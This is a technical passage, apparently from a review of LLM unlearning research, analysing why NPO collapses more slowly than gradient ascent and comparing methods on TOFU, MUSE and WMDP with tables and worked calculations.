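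Real examples also overlap much more than random vectors do. TOFU's questions, for instance, all ask about invented authors in similar wording. Suppose 400 forget inputs of length 1 share a label, and every pair has an inner product of 0.1. If all of them have the same probability and weight, the other 399 examples together change each example's score 39.9 times as much as the example itself does.

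A retained input whose inner product with every forget input is 0.1 receives a push of 40. Its score moves about 98 percent as fast as a forget score, although the input doesn't closely resemble any single forget example. NPO slows both movements by the same factor. The growth is still logarithmic, because all the forget scores fall together and W shrinks, but the classifier can barely distinguish what it should forget from what it should keep.

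The earlier √(Mt) limit on the distance from the starting model, where M is how far the loss can fall (at most 13.9 for NPO at β = 0.1), doesn't require orthogonality. It holds for a network of any depth, and also for NPO+RT, because the retain loss has a lower bound too. So a language model trained with NPO by gradient flow still can't diverge linearly, but logarithmic divergence is no longer guaranteed.

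### The gap from the retrained model

Minimising distance from the starting model is an odd goal for unlearning, since the retrained model is also some distance from it. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, instead calculate how far an unlearned model's outputs are from the retrained model's.

They begin with linear regression, where the model predicts x·θ and the loss is half the squared error, with a small penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² on large weights. There are N training examples in total, and the rows of X_f and X_r are the forget and retain inputs. The curvature of the retain loss is

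H = (1/N) X_rᵀX_r + λI

H describes how steeply the retain loss rises as the weights leave the retrained solution in each direction. Two matrices follow from it:

K_ff = X_f H⁻¹ X_fᵀ (forget self-leverage)

K_rf = X_r H⁻¹ X_fᵀ (retain cross-leverage)

The inverse of H gives the most weight to directions that the retain data barely constrain. A forget example therefore has high self-leverage if it differs from the retained examples, because the model can change its output on that example with little effect on the retained ones. The off-diagonal entries of K_ff measure the overlap between forget examples. K_rf measures how much an update on the forget examples changes the outputs on the retained ones.

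Let e be the vector of the retrained model's errors on the forget set (prediction minus label), ρ the strength of the forget term, and W the diagonal matrix of NPO weights. Write Δ for the difference between the unlearned and retrained parameters. Training settles where the retain gradient balances the forget gradient:

HΔ = (ρ/N) X_fᵀ W (e + X_f Δ)

The errors on the right are e + X_fΔ because the move from the retrained parameters has changed the predictions. Solving for Δ and multiplying by the retained inputs gives NPO's gap on the retain set:

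X_r Δ = (ρ/N) K_rf (I − (ρ/N) W K_ff)⁻¹ W e

The gap on the forget set has K_ff in place of K_rf at the front. Replacing W with the identity matrix gives the corresponding formula for GA+RT. (Zhao and colleagues omit the factor of 2 from the weight, which only rescales ρ.)

With one forget example the matrices become numbers. If k is the example's self-leverage, w its weight and s = ρk/N, the gap on that example is

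sw·e / (1 − sw)

At s = 0.5, GA+RT ends at a distance e from the retrained prediction, and a weight of 0.24 reduces this distance to 0.14e. At s = 0.9, the distance is 9e for GA+RT and 0.28e with the weight. The weight matters most when gradient ascent is close to unstable.

The formula describes a minimum only if sw is below 1. With many examples, the largest eigenvalue of (ρ/N) W^{1/2} K_ff W^{1/2} must be below 1. If this condition fails, the forget term curves downward more steeply in some direction than the retain loss curves upward, and the combined loss can fall without limit, which is the linear-regression form of collapse. Weights below 1 make the condition easier to meet.

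Even a perfectly stable run generally doesn't reproduce the retrained model. The gap on the forget set is zero only if ρ = 0, We = 0, or the forget inputs have no leverage in the relevant directions.

For NPO, the formula is an approximation even in linear regression. Zhao and colleagues fix each weight at its value at the retrained model, ignoring how it changes as the parameters move. This makes the equation linear and solvable, but it removes the property Theorem 2 depends on, as fixing the weights did in the *IMU* bounds. The formula can therefore describe NPO close to the retrained model, but it cannot show whether NPO collapses farther away.

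For neural networks, Zhao and colleagues replace the inputs with the gradients of the outputs and approximate the curvature near the retrained model. This adds a second approximation, which also holds only locally.

### Tests on images and on TOFU

The first tests used two small networks. One had 19,090 parameters and was trained on 4,000 MNIST images to recognise handwritten digits. The other had 12,562 parameters and classified CIFAR-10 photographs using features extracted by a larger, fixed network. The forget set was either 200 random images or all the images of one class. Zhao and colleagues started at the retrained model, followed the nearby stationary point as they introduced a weak forget term, and compared the change in the logits with the prediction.

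| Dataset | Forget set | Correlation on forget images (NPO) | Correlation on retained images (NPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| MNIST | One class | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | One class | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The formula predicts the pattern of changes well but their size much less well, with relative errors between 0.30 and 0.84. For GA+RT, the correlations are the same to two decimal places.

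This agreement arises because, on MNIST at β = 0.1, NPO's weights at the retrained model varied little between examples. They averaged 0.99 for random images and 0.79 for a whole class, so NPO was almost the same as GA+RT with a forget term 1 or 21 percent weaker. A developer could get the same effect by lowering ρ.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues tuned ρ separately for each method until its loss on 200 random forget images matched the retrained model's. The KL divergence from the retrained model on those images was 0.054 for NPO and 0.057 for GA+RT, a difference well within the variation between runs. Both methods classified 90.4 percent of the test images correctly. NPO had no visible advantage over a well-tuned GA+RT in this experiment.

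I would expect language models to behave differently, however, because an image label is a single prediction while an answer is many.

On MNIST, the retrained model's loss on a forgotten class averages about 4.4 nats, so βR is only about −0.44. In a TOFU run with Llama-3.2-1B, the retrained model's loss on the forget answers averaged 2.5 nats per token, compared with 0.13 for the original model. For a 20-token answer, R at the retrained model is about −47, which gives a weight of about 0.017 at β = 0.1.

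The weights would also vary widely across examples. Zhao and colleagues sorted the 200 forget examples of Forget05 into quarters by the retrained model's loss. The average difference between the two models was 1.2, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.5 nats per token, from the lowest-loss quarter to the highest. For 20-token answers, these differences correspond to weights of about 0.16, 0.03, 0.008 and 0.002, a spread that a single lower ρ could not reproduce.

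On TOFU, NPO ended up closer to the retrained model than GA+RT did. The table gives the KL divergence from the retrained model on answer tokens at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Data | GA+RT | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget01 | Forget | 3.49 | 1.69 |
| Forget01 | Retained | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Forget05 | Forget | 5.32 | 1.37 |
| Forget05 | Retained | 1.18 | 0.78 |

These runs used a standard training recipe and, unlike the MNIST experiment, did not compare the methods at equal forget loss. Part of NPO's lead may therefore come from GA+RT being trained too aggressively and for too long.

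Computing the leverage matrices for a whole language model is infeasible, so Zhao and colleagues approximated them using 5.6 million adapter parameters for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They scored each example before any unlearning. For NPO, the rank correlation between the scores and the actual deviations was 0.49 on Forget01 and 0.26 on Forget05 for retained examples. For forget examples, it was nearly zero on Forget01 and 0.21 on Forget05. Ranking the examples by their loss or gradient size worked about as well. The scores can help identify which retained examples to check, but they don't predict how large the damage will be.

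A more basic problem for the formula is that real unlearning starts at the original model, which can be far from the retrained one. In the small tests, the stationary points lay within 0.005 of the retrained parameters, while the original MNIST models were 3.4 to 4.1 away on average. When Zhao and colleagues started a GA+RT run from the original model, it settled at a different stationary point, where the formula's prediction had about zero correlation with the actual gap. They checked this on only one random seed, but it is reason enough not to use the formula to predict where an ordinary run will finish.

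### When gradient ascent provably unlearns

*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) proves that a single step of gradient ascent can unlearn an example. This seems at first to conflict with the case against gradient ascent.

Their networks assign one of two labels, y = 1 or y = −1, and have one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Long training pushes such a network towards a solution that separates the labels by a wide margin. At that solution, the parameters are approximately a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training example:

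θ ≈ Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇N(x_i; θ), with every λ_i ≥ 0

Here N is the network's output. A gradient ascent step on example l subtracts a multiple of y_l ∇N(x_l; θ). If the step size makes that multiple equal to λ_l, the example's term disappears, and the remaining sum has the same form as if the network had been trained on only the retained examples.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The original network is already close to a solution of the margin problem.
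- The squared length of every input lies between 0.9 and 1.1.
- The inner product of any two inputs is at most ε/(4mn), where m is the number of training examples, n is the number of hidden units and ε is at most 0.01.
- The step size suits the particular example. To forget several examples at once, each needs its own coefficient.

With 10 examples and 100 hidden units, the third assumption limits inner products to 0.0000025. Melamed and colleagues also tested the step size on a network trained on 10 examples in 1,000 dimensions, and step sizes far from the correct value gave clearly worse results.

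The theorem guarantees that the direction of the parameters is close to some approximate solution of the margin problem for the retained data. Matching the retrained model requires being close to such a solution, but a nonlinear network can have many of them, so closeness to one doesn't guarantee a match.

A linear classifier shows why the result is compatible with linear divergence. Suppose the inputs are orthogonal and have length 1, and every λ_i is 1. Then every example has a margin of 1, where the margin is the example's score, counted as positive on the side of the correct label. With the logistic loss, the correct step size is 1 + e, or about 3.72. One step takes the forgotten example's margin to 0, the same margin it would have under a classifier that never saw it.

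Repeating the step takes the margin to −1.9, then −5.1, then −8.8, after which it falls by about 3.7 with each step. The first step unlearns the example, and the later ones produce the linear divergence of Theorem 2. The retained examples keep their margin of 1 throughout because their inputs are orthogonal to the forgotten example's.

NPO would not stop at the right point either, because at β = 1 its weight is still 0.81 when the margin reaches 0. But it takes longer to overshoot, which is an advantage when nobody knows the correct step size.

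### What Adam does to the fading weight

Theorem 2 assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. Ignoring a correction for the first steps and a tiny constant in the denominator, each update is

−η · m / √v

This division partly offsets a drop in W that all the examples share. If W stays at its lower value, the division eventually cancels the drop completely.

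The cancellation takes time because, with the usual decay rates of 0.9 for m and 0.999 for v, m adapts within tens of steps and v only over thousands. If a parameter's gradient is 1 for 30 steps and 0.01 from then on, its updates under plain gradient descent shrink to 0.01 of their original size and stay there. The table shows the updates under Adam, including the correction for the first steps.

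| Steps since the gradient fell | Size of Adam's update, relative to η |
|---|---|
| 70 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 |
| 2,000 | 0.15 |
| 3,000 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 |

At step 100, the update is still about a fiftieth of full size. The Forget10 runs lasted about 125 steps, so most of NPO's slowdown should have remained throughout. It could disappear in a run of several thousand steps.

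In a real run W keeps shrinking, so a constant gradient of 0.01 overstates the recovery. Suppose again that W falls like e^{−βu}, where u is the number of nats the answer has lost. Once the gradient is small, √v falls by about 0.05 percent per step. If W falls faster than that, the updates shrink, which slows the fall of W until the two rates match. From then on, u grows by about 0.0005/β nats per step, or about 5 nats per 1,000 steps at β = 0.1. In this simple model, Adam changes NPO's logarithmic growth in u to linear growth, though it is still far slower than under gradient ascent.

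The constant in the denominator, usually 10⁻⁸, eventually ends this phase. If the gradient of a model with 7 billion parameters has length 1, a typical entry is about 10⁻⁵. Once W falls to about a thousandth, √v is down to about the size of the constant, and the updates begin to shrink with W again. At β = 0.1, that happens after a drop of about 76 nats.

NPO+RT should also keep more of its slowdown under Adam than NPO alone, because the gradient of the retain loss enters v too. If the retain gradient for some parameter fluctuates around zero with a typical size of 0.1, √v cannot fall much below 0.1. A forget gradient of 0.01 then contributes only about a tenth of a full update, however long the run lasts.

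The √(Mt) limit on parameter divergence assumes gradient flow, so using Adam also removes that guarantee. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 125 steps, t is at most 0.00125, and the limit for NPO at β = 0.1 would be about 0.13. A single full-size Adam step, which changes each of 7 billion parameters by 10⁻⁵, moves the parameter vector a distance of about 0.84.

The TOFU experiments by Zhang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on short runs. Even with AdamW, the KL divergence from the original model on the forget set levelled off under NPO, while it grew explosively under gradient ascent. Both methods used the same declining learning rate, which would flatten any curve towards the end but cannot explain the difference. Ten epochs are too few to reveal the slow recovery in the table. Testing for it would require running NPO for several thousand steps at a constant learning rate, once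 with AdamW and once with plain gradient descent, and tracking the log-likelihood of the forget answers.

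## What did experiments show about collapse under NPO?

The earliest evidence comes from the synthetic classification task in which Zhang and colleagues also varied β. Forget examples are more often labeled 1 and retain examples more often labeled 0, so removing the forget set noticeably changes the model's predictions.

### The synthetic test

Zhang and colleagues ran six losses for 2,000 steps of plain gradient descent. When the inputs were well separated, GA, GA+RT, NPO and NPO+RT all cut the KL divergence from the retrained model on forget inputs from 1.70 to below 0.005 within 1,200 steps.

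The divergence on the retain inputs kept growing under GA, even with the retain loss added. Under NPO+RT, it rose slowly and then levelled off.

NPO also used much larger learning rates than GA. Zhang and colleagues chose rates that kept training stable, which for GA were 0.0005 with separated inputs and 0.0001 when both sets came from the same distribution. NPO's rates were 10 and 500 times as large, respectively, so a small learning rate can't explain its stability.

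DPO with a retain loss also levelled off, even though its "winning" labels were random. This is expected because DPO's gradient fades too.

The test doesn't satisfy the conditions of Theorem 2. The matrix XXᵀ cannot be invertible because there are 200 forget examples in only 128 dimensions. The examples are also far from orthogonal because the random features pass through a ReLU and are never negative. Even two perpendicular inputs have feature vectors with a cosine of about 0.3. NPO's stability in this test therefore suggests that the slowdown extends somewhat beyond the cases the theorem covers.

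### TOFU in 2024

The same paper's language-model experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat on the TOFU benchmark. Zhang and colleagues ran each method for ten epochs and averaged the results over five random seeds. They compared the methods, each at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. This choice favors gradient ascent, which passes through its best point quickly.

Without a retain loss, GA collapsed. NPO's forget quality rose over several epochs and then leveled off. On Forget05, only NPO and its variants passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality.

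With a retain loss, GA still peaked early and then deteriorated. On Forget01, it peaked at the same step as without the retain loss. On Forget05 and Forget10, its forget quality peaked below 0.05 and then fell to nearly zero. NPO+RT held its plateau on all three tasks.

| Task | Methods with forget quality above 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Forget01 | Three NPO variants (nearly perfect) and some of the baselines |
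| Forget05 | NPO variants only |
| Forget10 | No baseline; only NPO+RT also kept most of its utility |

The Forget10 result matters most for the bounded-loss argument. NPO alone has the same lower bound and fading weight as NPO+RT, yet it did not both forget 400 pairs and keep the model useful. The forget loss slowed the damage, but the retain loss was needed to keep it small.

GA models produced gibberish, while models trained to answer "I don't know", directly or through DPO, tended to give that answer to commonsense questions too. NPO+RT answered forget questions with fluent sentences that followed the original template but contained the wrong facts, much as a model that had never seen the authors would.

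### How much retain loss?

Zhang and colleagues then varied the weight λ of the retain loss on Forget10 from 0 to 5. Model utility rose steadily. Forget quality also rose as λ went from 0 to 2, which surprised them, but fell between 2 and 5.

They conjecture that the retain loss preserves answer templates and grammar while the NPO loss removes the facts. The retrained model writes well-formed wrong answers, so a model that has lost its grammar scores poorly on forget quality. When the weight on the retain loss exceeded 2, the NPO term probably contributed too little to the total gradient to finish removing the facts.

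The first-order calculation from the previous section is consistent with this. In its example, the retain loss rose until W dropped below 1/3, but with a retain weight λ above 3 it would fall from the first step. A larger λ thus protects the model during the early steps, when W is close to 1 and barely reduces the forget gradient.

Larger forget sets needed a higher retain weight. Zhang and colleagues rearranged TOFU to forget 20, 30, 50 and 90 percent of its fictitious authors. With the standard weight of 1, NPO+RT was the only method to pass the threshold at 20 and 30 percent, but its forget quality fell to about 0.001 at 50 percent. Raising the weight to 5 brought forget quality back above 0.05 with a utility above 0.55, and a weight of 12 did the same at 90 percent.

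These results are impressive for such large forget sets, with two qualifications. First, TOFU supplies the paraphrased and wrong answers needed for forget quality only for the original Forget10 questions, so Zhang and colleagues measured forgetting on those questions even when the model had to forget nine times as many. Second, forgetting 90 percent leaves 400 pairs in the retain set, and the benchmark uses the same pairs to measure performance on retained authors. The model therefore trained on part of its utility test, with a heavy weight of 12.

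### How far should the model move on the forget set?

A larger KL divergence between the unlearned model's outputs on the forget set and the original model's might suggest that more has been forgotten. Some earlier unlearning objectives include a term that directly increases this divergence.

Zhang and colleagues found that a moderate divergence worked best. On TOFU, the divergence grew very large in the failed runs, GA and GA+RT, and settled at a moderate level under the NPO methods. In the synthetic test, GA and GA+RT failed with a very large divergence after 1,200 steps, while training on random labels with a retain loss produced a very small divergence and a model that forgot too little.

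A moderate divergence from the original model makes sense because the retrained model also diverges from it, by about 2.4 nats per token on the forget answers in Zhao and colleagues' TOFU run. But the experiments only show that moderate divergence and good unlearning occur together. A developer couldn't rely on this number alone, because a model can diverge from the original as much as the retrained model does and still behave differently from the retrained model.

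### The rerun by Fan and colleagues

Fan and colleagues repeated the TOFU comparison with the same model when they proposed SimNPO. Their "NPO" always includes a retain loss, so the table below lists it as NPO+RT. The last two columns give ROUGE scores for real authors and for the retained fictitious authors.

| Task | Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Real authors | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
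| Forget05 | Original model | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Forget05 | Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Forget05 | GA | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Forget05 | GA+RT | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Forget05 | NPO+RT | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Forget10 | GA | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Forget10 | GA+RT | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Forget10 | NPO+RT | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

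GA+RT and NPO+RT have almost the same utility but differ greatly in forget quality. Adding a retain loss to gradient ascent raises utility from 0.00 to 0.56, and replacing gradient ascent with NPO adds another 0.01.

On questions about real authors, which are in neither the forget set nor the retain set, NPO+RT answered nearly as well as the original model, while GA+RT did much worse. The utility score doesn't show this difference because it also averages in the truth ratio, which rose from 0.58 to 0.81 for GA+RT on the same questions. NPO seems to protect knowledge that the retain loss doesn't cover, which is where one would hope a fading gradient would help.

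The utility score also understates the damage that NPO does. Utility fell only from 0.62 to 0.57, while the model's overlap with the correct answers about retained authors fell from 0.98 to 0.47. These authors were in the retain set, so the model was losing facts that it was still being trained on.

The comparison isn't quite even, because Fan and colleagues searched over β and λ for NPO on both tasks but used the settings from earlier papers for gradient ascent. On Forget05, they also trained NPO for up to 20 epochs and kept the best model. Their table of forget-set scores is unreliable in places. Two columns are labelled as 1 minus the score, so that higher means more forgetting, but the collapsed gradient ascent model has 0.00 in both, where it should have 1.00. Only the rows for the original and retrained models seem to follow the label. This doesn't affect forget quality or utility,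 and the utilities above for the unlearned models agree with the nine scores they summarise.

Some of NPO's answers in this rerun show traces of collapse. One repeats the same sentence about an undisclosed name, and others contain stray German words such as "Hinweis". Both NPO and SimNPO answered a question about one invented author's writing style by repeating the word "running" and little else.

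### News, novels and hazardous biology

In MUSE, a benchmark built on longer, real texts, a model must forget either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. Separate tests measure whether the model can recite the text it was meant to forget, answer questions about it, and still answer questions about related text it should keep. Fan and colleagues report the following scores on the last test.

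| Retained knowledge | News | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.3 | 67.0 |
| Retrained model | 53.8 | 74.5 |
| GA | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GA+RT | 28.2 | 0.1 |
| NPO+RT | 37.6 | 23.7 |

NPO+RT preserves more knowledge than GA+RT on both News and Books, and on Books it damages the model but doesn't make it useless, as GA+RT does. Even with the retain loss, though, NPO+RT loses about a third of the knowledge it was meant to retain on News and almost two thirds on Books.

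On News, NPO+RT may have kept more knowledge than GA+RT partly because it forgot less. Its recitation score fell from 58.3 to 2.5, but its score on questions about the articles it was meant to forget fell only from 62.9 to 56.9, while the retrained model scored 33.3. NPO+RT lost 17 points on knowledge it should have kept and 6 on knowledge it should have removed, compared with 26 and 32 for GA+RT. This explanation doesn't apply to Books, where both methods drove the forget scores to zero.

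MUSE also measures privacy leakage, or how easily an observer could tell that the model had trained on the forget set. A perfect score is zero. On News, NPO+RT moved the score from −98.7 to 108.9, about as far above zero as the original model was below it. Small differences on this measure are not very reliable, because the paper gives SimNPO's score on Books as −31.17 in the text and −19.82 in the table.

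None of these MUSE runs tests NPO without a retain term. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) includes NPO without one in its comparison on News.

| Added term | Retained knowledge, GA | Retained knowledge, NPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| KL penalty on retain data | 23.1 | 33.3 |
| Retain loss | 34.2 | 38.6 |

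Without a retain loss, NPO destroyed the model's retained knowledge as completely as gradient ascent did. This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a bounded loss is enough to prevent collapse. With the retain loss, the two methods differed by 4 points, about half the gap that Fan and colleagues found.

The NPO model may have collapsed less deeply than the GA model. When Wang, Deng and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits, the NPO model's score recovered to 27.9, while the GA model's stayed at zero. This slight change to the weights brought back some of what NPO had suppressed, which suggests that NPO had moved them less far than GA had.

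The implementation may also be partly responsible. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) point out in *OpenUnlearning* that the TOFU and MUSE codebases use different formulations of NPO. This difference could matter a lot. For example, a version that averages the log-ratio over tokens would slow down much later on long passages.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests a model's knowledge of hazardous subjects with multiple-choice questions. Fan and colleagues ran NPO on its biology section for 125 steps, using the Zephyr-7B model and a retain weight of 5. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 65 to 26 percent, about the same as random guessing among four options. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 59 to 44 percent.

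Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles the model's internal representations of hazardous text, did less harm to the model than NPO. It left accuracy at 57 percent on MMLU and 32 percent on hazardous questions. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to RMU updating only three layers, while NPO updated the whole network.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to the text a model writes. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) compared free-form answers from Zephyr-7B before and after unlearning. NPO's answers to forget prompts became long runs of punctuation and nonsense, and its answers to ordinary MMLU questions changed too. On one measure of word overlap with the original model's answers, NPO scored 0.016 and RMU 0.249, even though the NPO model still picked the right multiple-choice options.

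Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, found much the same on WMDP's biology questions, where the NPO model answered a question about bacterial secretion systems by repeating the same few symbols. They used greedy decoding, always taking the most likely next token, which encourages repetition, so ordinary sampling might look a little better. Still, these models behave very differently from the fluent NPO+RT models on TOFU, and the change on ordinary questions suggests that the damage isn't limited to the forget prompts.

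### Where NPO ranks now

NPO ranks quite differently across newer comparisons, depending mainly on how they define success. Dorna and colleagues built a common codebase for unlearning research and compared eight methods on TOFU, with 27 tuning runs each. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of three scores, including a forgetting score that is higher when the model remembers less.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
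|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| GA+RT | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

NPO ties with two other methods for fourth place, far behind SimNPO. But its utility score is nearly perfect, and that score includes the fluency of its answers to questions from the forget set. By that measure, a well-tuned NPO doesn't collapse on TOFU.

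A low privacy score lowers NPO's overall result. The score is based on attacks that try to tell whether a text was in the training data, and it is high when the unlearned model responds to these attacks like the retrained model. NPO forgets more than the retrained model (0.52 against 0.31), so an attacker can identify the forget examples by the low probability the model assigns them. We would expect this overshooting from the formula for W.

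The ranking depends on this choice. Without privacy, the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility puts GA+RT first at 0.87, with NPO at 0.68 and SimNPO at 0.48. GA+RT overshoots too badly to deserve first place, which is a reason to include the privacy score. Dorna and colleagues warn that other reasonable ways of combining the scores change the order. They also tuned the methods without looking at privacy, because measuring it requires the retrained model, and a developer who tuned for less forgetting might well have found a better NPO run.

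*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) used the same codebase with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and reported much more favorable results. On unaltered questions, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO (which adds plausible alternative answers for the model to prefer) had the best balance of forgetting and utility among six methods. Their forget quality ranged from 0.919 to 0.999 across the 1, 5 and 10 percent tasks. A model can match the retrained model on a truth-ratio test and still differ greatly from it on a privacy test, because the tests measure different properties of the output.

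NPO ranks less favourably on WMDP. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) tested 12 methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both multiple-choice and open questions. SimNPO, a descendant of NPO, did best among the methods that drive the model away from its starting point. NPO is now mostly a strong baseline that SimNPO usually beats.

### Long runs and repeated requests

Most of these experiments are short. Even the run that forgot 90 percent of TOFU would have taken only about 1,125 steps at the usual batch size and number of epochs. That run didn't collapse, but it relied on a retain weight of 12 and a learning rate that declined to zero. It was also too short to test whether Adam eventually undoes NPO's slowdown.

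Deletion requests arrive over time, so a developer may have to run NPO many times on the same model. *ICCU* (2026) includes NPO as a baseline and applies it to each request in turn. The logarithm in Theorem 2 is less reassuring here, because the answers in a new request haven't been forgotten yet. Their log-ratios start near zero and their weights near 1, whether the developer takes the original model or the latest one as the reference, so each request begins with steps about as large as gradient ascent's. The damage slows down within each request, but it can grow in proportion to the number of requests unless the retain loss repairs it in between. If one request shifts a retained score by 0.5, ten similar requests could shift it by 5.

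Fan and colleagues tested a sequence of unlearning requests on MUSE News. After the same number of requests, NPO had removed less of the targeted knowledge than SimNPO and preserved less of the knowledge meant to be kept.

In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), SimNPO's retained-knowledge score on MUSE News fell 37 percent over four successive unlearning requests, from 0.475 after the first to 0.298 after the fourth. Most of the drop came with the second and fourth requests. Adding a loss term that separates the internal representations of forget and retain data reduced the drop to 3 percent, but forgetting was weaker by the end. With that term at 0.3 of its normal strength, the score fell to 0.061, lower than without the term.

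That experiment didn't include NPO, but there is little reason to expect NPO to do better, given how it compared with SimNPO in the sequence that Fan and colleagues ran. A developer who plans to use NPO repeatedly should measure retained knowledge after every request, since a good result after the first request is weak evidence of a good result after the fourth.

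## Where does the adaptive weight misallocate effort?

W depends on how far an answer's log-likelihood has fallen since unlearning began. A developer would rather have it depend on how much of the answer the model still knows. Fan and colleagues call this mismatch "reference model bias", and they blame it for an early loss of utility and for an uneven split of effort between forget examples.

### The first epoch

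Since W equals 1 for every answer at the first step, NPO begins as gradient ascent. On Forget05, Fan and colleagues found that the weights already varied a good deal between answers in the first epoch, but most were still close to 1. In the early epochs, utility dropped further under NPO than under SimNPO, their alternative without a reference model. They argue that shrinking the weight later cannot undo this damage.

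W stays near 1 only while the answer's log-likelihood has barely moved, so a weight near 1 isn't in itself a sign of damage. The first epoch on Forget05 lasts about six steps at a batch size of 32, and the learning rate rose from zero during it, so the average step was about half size. Gradient ascent is also gentle at this stage, while the tokens are still likely.

SimNPO's weight also differs from NPO's in scale, not just shape, because SimNPO divides each forget gradient by the length of the answer. For a 20-token answer with a probability of 0.9 per token, SimNPO's weight at the first step is about 0.04 (at β = 2.5), while NPO's is 1. Fan and colleagues partly offset this with a smaller retain weight λ, which they searched between 0.05 and 0.25 for SimNPO and between 0.5 and 1.5 for NPO. At the midpoints of those ranges, SimNPO's forget term starts out a bit less than a third as strong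 as NPO's, relative to the retain term. A developer could make NPO's forget term start out about as weak by raising λ.

At the end of training, utility was 0.57 for NPO and 0.58 for SimNPO, so the early difference had mostly disappeared. NPO could train for up to 20 epochs and SimNPO for up to ten, which gave NPO more time to recover. The early drop should matter more in a short run, or in one without a retain loss to restore utility afterward.

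### Long and short answers

R is the sum of the tokens' log-ratios, so W falls sooner for a long answer than for a short one. The table gives the weight at β = 0.1 when every token has lost 0.5 nats, for example by falling in probability from 0.90 to 0.55.

| Answer length (tokens) | R (nats) | W |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −5 | 0.76 |
| 20 | −10 | 0.54 |
| 50 | −25 | 0.15 |
| 100 | −50 | 0.013 |

The model has forgotten every token equally, yet the 10-token answer has more than fifty times the weight of the 100-token answer. When each answer's weight W has fallen to 0.1, the average token probability has dropped from 0.90 to about 0.05 in the short answer, but only to 0.67 in the long one.

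Fan and colleagues found that NPO did worse on short answers than on long ones, the reverse of what the argument above would predict. On Forget05, forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 on the longer half. They argue that long answers are easier to unlearn, since models tend to produce long text of lower quality, and that NPO spends effort on them that the short answers needed.

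I don't think these two numbers support that conclusion. Each half contains 100 questions. By the usual approximation, p-values of 0.58 and 0.81 correspond to largest gaps of about 0.11 and 0.09 between the truth-ratio distributions, so the gaps differ by about two questions in a hundred. Both halves also pass the 0.05 threshold easily. Forget quality penalises overshooting, so a slightly lower score on short answers could mean that NPO pushed them too far, as we would expect from the table.

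A synthetic experiment by the same researchers gives cleaner evidence. They trained a small GPT-2 model on sequences from ten-state Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Retain sequences mostly moved among states 1 to 3, one group of forget sequences among 4 to 6, and another among 7 to 9, with a 20 percent chance of leaving those states at each step. They measured forgetting by the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the true transition probabilities on forget sequences. A model that has seen only retain sequences should treat all ten states as equally likely after state 7, because the retain chain rarely reaches state 7 but moves from it to any state with equal probability.

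In the first version, the retain sequences and one forget group had 20 states per sequence, and the other forget group had five. The two forget groups were otherwise alike. The retrained model had a divergence of 0.44 on the short sequences, and NPO harmed the retain predictions more than SimNPO did in reaching that value. Length therefore matters, and here the short sequences were harder for NPO than the long ones.

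Gradient ascent may cause the misallocation as much as W does. Until the weights shrink, long answers affect the update more because their gradients sum over more tokens. Fan and colleagues also divided each gradient by the answer's length in GA+RT, which has no adaptive weight, and forget quality on Forget05 was significantly better than with standard GA+RT. Some of SimNPO's advantage therefore comes from dividing by length.

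### Answers the model had memorised well

Fan and colleagues also argue that NPO gives too little weight to strongly memorised answers, because a high π_ref(y|x) increases the denominator of W and so reduces W.

This claim is wrong at the first step, when π_θ equals π_ref and every weight is 1 regardless of π_ref. It can only apply later in training, where it holds for two answers that have become equally unlikely, since the one that started out more likely has fallen further. But answers that start with different probabilities don't usually become equally unlikely at the same moment.

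In a simple model, two answers have the same length and separate parameters, so neither affects the other. The tokens of one start at a probability of 0.99 and those of the other at 0.1. Gradient ascent pushes on each token's logit with strength 1 − p, which starts at 0.01 for the first answer and 0.9 for the second, so the weakly memorised answer loses log-likelihood much faster. After equal drops in log-likelihood, it still has the larger 1 − p and still falls faster. The strongly memorised answer therefore has the higher R, and so the higher weight W, at every later time. Shared parameters could change that, but the formula gives no general reason to expect strongly memorised answers to get too little weight.

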